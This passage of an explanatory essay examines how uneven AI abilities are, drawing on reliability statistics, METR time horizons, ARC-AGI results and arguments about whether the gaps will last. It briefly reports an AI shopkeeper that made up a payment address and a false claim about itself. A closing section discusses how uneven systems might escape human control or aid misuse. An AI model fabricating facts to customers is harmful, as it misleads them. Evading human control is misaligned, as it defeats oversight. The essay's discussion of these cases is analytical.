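s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ

δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 across the seven models. In six of them, this shift was too small to outweigh the preference for walking short distances, and they switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance because its initial preference for walking was weak. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was 0.9, and a shift of −2.5 lowers that to −1.6, or a 17% probability of walking.

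R&D World reported a more precise claim from an earlier version of the paper, that the distance influenced six models 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal of washing the car. The researchers had replaced each phrase in turn and measured how much the answer changed. In the revised version, a more neutral replacement gives ratios of 1.2 to 19, so Li and colleagues now treat this result as qualitative and rely on the experiment with distances.

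### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model that recommends driving may have understood the problem, or it may simply favour driving. To find out, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by one small fact. Replacing a couch with a lamp, for example, makes it possible to carry the object by hand. A model that understands the requirement should choose the more demanding option only when it is necessary. These are the results for some of the ten models, which the researchers tested in July 2026:

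| | Chose the demanding option when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had answered Wunderlich's question correctly all ten times, and it made almost no errors when the demanding option was necessary. But when that option was unnecessary, the model chose it nearly twice as often as people did. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters mostly agreed.

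Problems like the original remained the hardest. When an object had to be at the destination, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time. The ten models recommended driving 46% of the time on average when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car. Such variants are better evidence about current models than the original question, which developers could have included in their training data after it became famous.

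Progress is hard to establish even on the original question. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later, undated poll, walking received 36 of 49 votes. The company's pages also include one response from Claude Opus 4.8, which was correct.

### Asking again and rephrasing

A test that gives credit for a single success in several attempts hides inconsistency. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each task, it will solve 99% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 51% of them all three times. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) shows this difference in recent models. Its 161 tasks involve interpreting scientific images, and each model attempts every task three times. In November 2026 the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 tasks, or 64%. Models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, and the leaders differed from the rest mainly in how consistently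 they solved them.

Voting can remove some of this inconsistency. A model that is right 70% of the time, like GPT-5 on the car-wash question, would reach 92% if it took the majority of 11 independent answers. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right four times out of ten, would fall to about 25%, because voting makes the more common answer even more likely.

Some variation has nothing to do with the model's ability. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a limit on how reliable any model can be, because the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. More context can remove part of this uncertainty, but people may also disagree about what a good answer is. This result is theoretical, and it explains few of the errors in reading clocks, because a clock has one correct reading.

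*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) measures sensitivity to wording by comparing ordinary accuracy with the share of instructions that a model follows in all ten versions of a prompt. On instructions about the number of words, GPT-5 dropped from 96.0% to 88.0% and the smaller Qwen3-32B from 83.1% to 40.0%. If the ten results had been independent, the scores would have dropped to about 66% and 16%. The failures were therefore concentrated in certain prompts, and the stronger model was much less sensitive to wording.

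The text around a question can matter even more. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of several conditions. The model never answered correctly without additional instructions, but it was right 85% of the time when told to work through the situation, task, action and result. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same kind of instruction on Sonnet 4.6. With the instruction alone, the model answered correctly all 20 times. When the instruction was part of a longer prompt of the sort companies use in products, the model answered correctly 6 times with one such prompt and never with another.

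Jo's result doesn't establish that the instruction improved the model's reasoning, because the experiment had no version of the question in which walking was correct. Li and colleagues tested three general instructions on four models with their paired questions, and only one of the 12 combinations showed a clear improvement, a small one. The follow-up to Jo's study is more convincing evidence of improved reasoning, since all 20 correct answers also mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

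### Do errors become more random with scale?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, distinguish fixed gaps in a model's abilities from poor reliability by splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 when errors are completely consistent and approaches 1 when they are mostly random.

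Two models that both answer 90 of 100 questions correctly can have very different levels of error-incoherence. If one always misses the same ten questions, its variance is 0, and so is its error-incoherence. If the other has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, its average score per question is 0.9. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so 90% of its error is random and its error-incoherence is 0.9.

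The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Errors became more random the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Harder questions require more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were more random in longer attempts than in shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate.

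The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent, while their errors on the hardest ones became more random or stayed about as random. Hägele and colleagues describe the trend for the hardest questions as noisy. They found a clearer trend in small networks trained to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as these networks grew, but bias fell much faster.

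A model can become more reliable overall even as a larger share of its error becomes random. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.08 and variance from 0.10 to 0.08, the random share doubles from 25% to 50%, but the total error drops from 0.40 to 0.16. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, which supports the fifth premise. However, the errors that remain on easy questions are increasingly consistent, so neither repeated attempts nor voting will correct them. For example, 33 models failed the car-wash question every time.

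On hard questions, combining answers works better. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to each science question reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers. This is seldom possible when a model acts in the world, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

### Small error rates over long tasks

If a model has probability p of getting each step of a task right, and the steps are independent, it completes all n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. The same formula applies to an exact answer of many tokens.

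| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that is right 99% of the time seems very reliable in conversation but would fail most tasks of 100 steps. The same arithmetic makes progress on long tasks look sudden, because a model with a tenth of the error rate can handle tasks ten times as long. Stanford HAI reports that the best success rate on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%. For a 20-step task, this would correspond to per-step accuracy rising from about 90% to 98%.

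The formula underestimates the share of projects completed if errors cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a model completes 99 of 100 projects perfectly and gets every step of the last one wrong because it misunderstood the instructions. Its success rate per step is 99%, but it completes 99% of the projects rather than the 37% the formula predicts.

It is also too pessimistic if the model can correct its errors. A model that makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%, and it completes 90% of 100-step tasks. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on simulated requests from bank customers. Claude Opus 5 scored 69.4 out of 100 for recovering from errors, while GPT-5.5 scored 37.9. Benchmark scores only partly predicted such differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on knowledge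 and reasoning tests but worse than expected on the bank requests, where it scored 39.7 for choosing the right action.

In other cases one error makes the next more likely. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that larger models start an answer with better knowledge but lose more accuracy as it goes on, as one fabrication leads to another. This doesn't change the chance of completing a task without any error, because the effect begins only after the first one. It matters for tasks that tolerate a few mistakes, since a model that makes one may then make many. The largest model in the main comparison had only 14 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to leading models.

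### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures reliability and ability together. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people on tasks, mostly in software, that took from seconds to many hours. They then gave the tasks to models and fitted a curve to the success rates:

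P(t) = S(β · (ln h − ln t))

P(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, S is the S-shaped curve from the capability indices, and h is the 50% horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which P is 0.8, which equals h divided by 4^(1/β). The flatter the curve, the further the 80% horizon lies below the 50% horizon.

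METR's estimates for two Claude models from 2025 show how large the gap can be. The last column gives the 80% horizon that would follow if a model had the same independent chance of failing in every minute of work:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |

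The 50% horizon grew almost fivefold between these two models, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. Opus 4.5 could complete some very long tasks but still failed a fifth of tasks that take a person half an hour. Its 80% horizon was far below what it would have been if its errors were independent, so its failures probably depended on the type of task as well as the length.

Comparing only one pair of models can exaggerate the difference. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours. In the original study, both the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. Models are therefore completing longer tasks at a fixed level of reliability, which is good evidence for a weak form of the fifth premise. But the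 tasks they complete reliably are still much shorter than the longest ones they sometimes complete.

The time horizons of recent models are hard to measure because the available tasks are too short. In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. In March 2026, a correction to METR's statistical method lowered its estimates for some recent models by up to 20%.

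### Abilities lost between versions

On the car-wash question, GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time, but the newer and larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times out of ten. Chance is unlikely to explain differences of this size. But Wunderlich used each company's default settings, including how long a model reasons before it answers, and these can change between versions. The newer OpenAI models may therefore have been able to answer correctly under different settings.

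A flaw in the test can also make a model appear to have lost an ability. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The share of prime numbers that the model correctly identified as prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they also tested composite numbers, the older version called almost every number prime and the newer one called almost every number composite. Neither version could do the task, and the update had only changed which answer the model usually gave. Like the car-wash question, the test needed cases in which the other answer was correct.

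Controlled experiments give better evidence that an update can reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared several models with versions trained to respond more warmly, using medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, and the training raised the chance of an error by 7.43 percentage points on average. The training was not meant to change answers about medicine or trivia, so this is an unintended side effect of the kind that interference and forgetting can produce. Before a release, companies can test for such losses only in the abilities they think to check.

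## Has unevenness shrunk as models improved?

Researchers can also compare successive models with people on the same tasks to test directly whether abilities grow evenly. The result depends on how they define evenness, because a model's weakest abilities can improve while the gaps between its abilities widen.

### A higher floor, a smaller gap or fewer valleys

A valley is an ability that lies below the human level. Suppose three generations of a model have these scores, in standard deviations above or below the human average:

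| Generation | Mathematics | Law | Planning | Visual puzzles | Gap between best and worst | Valleys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

The lowest score rises from −2 to 0.5, and both valleys disappear, but the gap between the best and worst ability more than doubles. Generation C is the most uneven of the three, yet it cannot have a savant profile because none of its abilities is below the human level.

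There is good evidence that models have improved at their weakest skills. For example, the best score on reading clocks rose from 13% to 67% in a year. For older models, the evidence is mixed on whether the gap between their strongest and weakest skills has shrunk. GPT-5's profile was slightly more uneven than GPT-4's, but the gap narrowed in the two-test example with Gemini.

The spike in mathematics may since have moved beyond what human scores can measure. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science open since 1979. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof passed three independently written proof-checking programs, but there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so there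 are no human scores from which to calculate a z-score. If the proofs hold, the gap between mathematics and any remaining valley has probably widened.

The same week, Artificial Analysis released a benchmark that points to a possible weakness in controlling robots. Nine language models write code to steer a simulated humanoid robot through ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts and played a toy piano perfectly. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of five dishes in the rack.

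Almost any adult can load a washing machine with their own hands, but they might do badly too if they had to write code for a robot with three-fingered hands to do it. The controls also matter. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five attempts in ten to all ten, without any change to the model.

### Scores on the ARC tests

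The ARC-AGI series is the best record of how models' weak spots change, because its designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for models. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of coloured-grid puzzles as ARC-AGI-1, but makes them harder. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a sequence of moves.

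People have solved every ARC-AGI-2 task without prior training. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a post about OpenAI's o3 which estimated that a smart person would score over 95% on the test and that o3 might score under 30%. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve 100% of the games, so each game is within human ability, but a typical person could still fail some.

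ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in its yearly contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Commercial models had caught up earlier. In March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated, and attributed this largely to scaffolding, the software that developers build around a model.

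On ARC-AGI-3, every leading model scored below 1% at launch. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1% in May. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation examined 160 of their games that month and found three recurring errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that score scandalous for a model from a generation that could refute a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Doing advanced mathematics while failing almost completely at simple games is very close to a savant profile.

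The combination did not last long. These are the later scores, the first from September 2026 and the others from the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

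### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the program that shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize compares companies on equal terms using the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

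Models seem to lose most of their points with the Standard harness because they fail to carry information over. When GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort rose from medium to maximum, its score with that harness rose from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, its score barely changed, from 98.4% to 98.6%. A model that could not work out the rules of the games would have failed with either harness. The paper that won first prize in ARC Prize's 2026 contest also concerned memory. Faisal describes its method as giving a model a complete record of what it has seen and done, which the model can search with code.

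Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. People remember their last move without writing it down, so the Provider Adapter puts the model in a situation closer to a person's. The Standard harness reveals poor note-taking, a weakness that could return in any long task where nobody has built a memory for the model. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count the adapter as a "capability contortion". By their standard, the valley had narrowed by December but might not have closed. If the memory software counts as part of the system, the valley closed in just over five months.

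### General growth or targeted effort

A score can rise because a system has become more capable in general or because people have worked on that kind of task. The contest entries show how much targeted work can raise a score. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, reached 13.33% on the public tasks with a program that has no neural network and needs about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task. They also adapted the program to rediscover equations from data, so its method isn't limited to puzzles. But neither system could draft a contract, and if the test measured only general ability, systems without it should have scored lower.

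ARC puzzles also suit a technique called refinement, which ARC Prize (2025) saw as the main theme of that year's contest. A program proposes a rule, checks it against the puzzle's solved examples, and revises it. Many everyday tasks have no solved examples, so this technique may improve puzzle scores without improving much else.

ARC-AGI-3 uses hidden games, so, as ARC Prize points out, a model can't memorise them. But a developer could still target the test by training on many similar games, and nobody could tell from the score whether that had happened.

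Robot control offers another way to separate the two explanations, because several models took the same tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores for long programming tasks (FrontierSWE v2) and for a simulated robot with two arms (RoboDojo):

| Model | Programming | Robot control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.3% | 27.6% |
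| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 29.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | 64.9% |

From Fable 5.1 to 5.2, the lower score rose far more than the higher one, as expected if the model's abilities were becoming more even. But GPT-6 Astra was nearly as good as Fable 5.2 at programming and less than half as good at controlling the robot. Strong general ability therefore didn't automatically bring skill at robot control, and Anthropic probably did something specific to robotics. The company says Fable 5.2 improved even on robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on, which is consistent with transfer from training on other robot tasks.

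Even within robotics, the gap between two models can depend on the test. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were almost equal on RoboDojo, but Astra scored 46.1 points to Fable's 29.1 on the humanoid benchmark.

### Selecting tasks that models fail

When test designers choose tasks because models fail them, the scores can give a misleading picture of progress in either direction.

Looking only at scores on each new test when it is released understates progress. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of task that nearly everyone can do, and models fail 200 of them in one year, 50 the next and 10 the year after. A designer who builds a new test each year from the current failures would report a score near zero all three times, even though 95% of the original failures had disappeared.

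Following one such test over time makes progress look faster than it is. Suppose a model solves each of 100 tasks on half of its attempts. A designer runs the model once on every task and keeps the 50 or so that it fails. The model's score on these tasks is zero by construction, but it would score about 50% on a second run without having improved. Designers can reduce this effect by selecting only tasks that several models fail repeatedly.

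The human baseline has a similar bias. ARC Prize tests its games on people and calibrates their difficulty accordingly, so a human success rate of 100% partly reflects this selection. A designer could instead collect tasks that are easy for models and hard for people, which would make human ability look uneven.

The choice of tasks has less effect on how long a weakness lasts after it is discovered. Chollet introduced the original ARC puzzles in 2019, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was still below the human average on them in 2025. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about a year, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months with the Provider Adapter. Developers evidently fix known weaknesses faster than they used to, though they may also be putting more effort into each new test. This doesn't show how many weaknesses remain undiscovered.

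Progress on one version of ARC-AGI also carried over poorly to the next. Models that had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The games in ARC-AGI-3 require exploration and goal-setting that the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles don't, so the low scores revealed a new weakness, not the return of an old one. The next version, planned for early 2027, will test the invention of new ideas. Most people would find that hard too, so the designers may be running out of tasks that are easy for people but hard for models.

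An unbiased estimate would need a random sample of ordinary tasks, chosen before anyone had seen how models do on them. Kelly and colleagues' simple tasks are not such a sample either, because the researchers chose them to make failures surprising. Still, the best models' high scores on them suggest that elementary failures have become rare.

### Mollick on Claude Fable 5.2

The kinds of weaknesses that remain may also have changed. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an AI system that ran a small shop for Anthropic employees. It sometimes told customers to send payment to an address it had made up, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. It once told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie.

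In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI after using it before its November 2026 release. By AGI he means an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. He thinks the model's unevenness no longer consists of simple errors or made-up facts, and is harder to describe.

Mollick's tests included hardware, business and literature. On its first attempt, Fable wrote six working games for a small keyboard with a few lighted keys, apparently without public instructions. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about parks and water projects before cities invited bids. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the same plan from a team of MBA students. He ended the test before the business opened, so we can't tell from it whether Fable would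 have run the business better than the system in Toner's example ran its shop.

In the third test, Fable rebuilt a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major factual errors, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week website with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model also interpreted poems confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. It corrected each fault within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's judgement, his own instructions or a difference in taste.

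This is one informed user's judgement, based on tasks he chose himself, without scores or a human comparison group. He also compares the results with expert work. An average adult asked to build a website about Auden might produce something equally dull, so such poor taste would not count as a weakness relative to ordinary people.

Mollick has continued to describe AI as jagged even as its failures have changed. In April 2025, he called o3 and Gemini 2.5 a form of "Jagged AGI" because they were superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others (quoted in Willison, 2025). In December 2025, he still called the jagged frontier a key feature of AI in *The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025).

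In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Fable 5.2 is no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and worth using mainly for difficult, complex or long tasks. If he is right, the latest gains improved the strongest abilities more than the weakest, though everyday tasks may also leave little room for improvement. In *AI #197* he wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways.

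### Why unevenness may last

The case for lasting unevenness has three premises:

1. Language models differ from people in architecture, training data and objectives.
2. What a system finds easy or hard depends on its architecture and history.
3. Developers remove the flaws that hurt a system in the work they built it for, and flaws elsewhere remain.

Therefore, however capable a system becomes, it will find some things hard that people find easy.

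Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely mainly on the first two. They point out that people learn languages easily but struggle with abstract logic, can hold little in working memory, and lose skills they don't practise. Evolution gave people this pattern, and there is no reason training on text should produce the same one. They therefore expect even the most capable AI systems to sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks.

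Morris and colleagues also expect unevenness to last, and call it a structural property of current architectures and scaling methods. They cite research on emergent abilities, whose interpretation is disputed, and a 2013 finding that neural networks have blind spots. The 2013 finding shows that blind spots arise, but not that they persist as models improve.

The idea that flaws persist when they don't hurt performance fits narrow systems best. Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories didn't make him lose at chess, so playing chess gave him no reason to correct it. A language model's job, however, includes most of what people do on a computer. A system trained to run a large company would need planning, persuasion, engineering and security skills, and its developers would notice if any were missing. Mistakes in rare everyday situations, such as a trip across the street to have new tyres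 fitted, still go uncorrected.

Even if all three premises are true, they establish only that the profile will differ from a person's. Generation C's pattern of abilities is very unlike a person's, yet all of them are above the human average. Savant profiles will last only if some abilities stay well below the human level, and the quick rise in ARC scores is evidence against that for any weakness developers can identify and measure.

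### Why unevenness may be temporary

The opposing argument starts from the ability to learn:

1. Learning new skills is itself an ability, and it improves as systems advance.
2. A system with enough of this ability can learn anything that people can.
3. It can also discover which skills it lacks.
4. It has the data, computation and permission to acquire them.

Therefore a sufficiently advanced system will repair its own deficits, and today's unevenness belongs to a passing stage.

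Morris and colleagues describe this possibility as an alternative to their own view. In their version, an advanced AGI could, by definition, improve its own learning until it had no relative deficits. ARC Prize similarly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Under such a definition, the second premise is true of any AGI, but whether scaling will produce one remains open.

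How GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar games provides some evidence that models are getting better at learning. The model reduced the games to compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. But it learned these rules within a single game and its parameters did not change, so the next user would not benefit unless developers saved the rules in some form.

Mollick's tests suggest that finding a weakness can be harder than fixing it. Fable could fix a dull website as soon as he complained, but it had not detected the problem on its own. A system can correct itself most easily where it can check its own results, as in mathematics or the ARC puzzles, and least easily in matters of taste and judgement. The weaknesses that last longest could therefore be those the system is worst at detecting.

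Self-repair would also not by itself even out a system's abilities, because a system that can improve its planning can improve its mathematics too. The gap would shrink only if the system devoted more effort to its weak abilities or if its strong ones approached a limit. Both arguments can therefore be right if abilities stay uneven but savant profiles disappear.

### Spikes, smooth agents and risk

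Whether a more even system is safer depends on the kind of danger. Morris and colleagues use the term "Golem Problem" for a system that has superhuman skill in one field but lacks the common sense to use it safely. Such a system might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. A system with great skill in coding or science could also help a malicious user do serious harm.

But gaps in ability can also limit what a system does by itself. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes reasoning, specialist knowledge and practical organisation. A system that lacks one of these would depend on people to fill the gap, and they might stop the attack. Morris and colleagues therefore think an uneven system may be less likely to escape human control than one that is competent at everything. They regard improvement in a system's weakest abilities as a warning sign, both because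 complex plans require broad competence and because new exceptional strengths are then more likely to develop.

A system's weakness at some skill protects people only if a harmful plan requires that skill and nobody else can supply it. Suppose a plan has three stages, and a system succeeds at two of them 95% of the time but at the third only 5% of the time. If the system acts alone, the plan succeeds 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.5% of the time. If a human accomplice handles the third stage with a 90% success rate, the plan succeeds 81% of the time. The weakness therefore hardly reduces the risk of misuse, even though it greatly reduces the risk from the system acting alone.

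Spikes in ability could also speed up AI research. Morris and colleagues note that engineering is a major bottleneck in the field, so a system with exceptional coding skills could help even if it had few research ideas of its own. They also expect that uneven systems would tend to complement workers, who could do what the systems cannot, whereas smooth systems might have little effect on the labour market until they became cheaper than people, and then replace many workers quickly. They offer these as hypotheses and call for research to test them.

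Evaluators also have to decide how much weight to give a system's best and worst performance. Coey's *On Jaggedness* argues that the best case matters most when one success is enough, as with a mathematical proof, and the worst case when one failure can be catastrophic. It also warns that worst-case tests can mislead if a system is very uneven, since its strengths may be enormous by the time its last weakness disappears.

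### Why average scores mislead users

When an AI system's abilities are uneven, its published benchmark average is less informative to an organisation that uses it, because the organisation's mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's. In the model Gans (2026) presents in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an organisation's losses exceed those on the benchmark exactly when the tasks it does most are the ones the system handles worst.

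If bᵢ is the share of task type i in the benchmark, wᵢ its share of the organisation's work and eᵢ the system's error rate on it, the difference between the two overall error rates is

Σ (wᵢ − bᵢ) · eᵢ

Suppose a system makes errors on 2% of drafting tasks, 2% of coding tasks and 26% of scheduling tasks. On a benchmark with equal shares of each, its error rate is 10%. An office that spends 80% of its time on scheduling and 10% on each of the others would see an error rate of 21.2%, and an office that does no scheduling would see 2%. If the system had an error rate of 10% on all three kinds of task, the benchmark result would match the error rate in both offices.

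The benchmark also understates the benefit of fixing a weakness. Cutting the scheduling error rate from 26% to 10% would lower the benchmark's error rate by about 5 percentage points and the first office's by nearly 13. Gans recommends that organisations consider auditing their own mix of tasks before committing to a system, and that providers publish results for each type of task so that users can weight them to match their own work.
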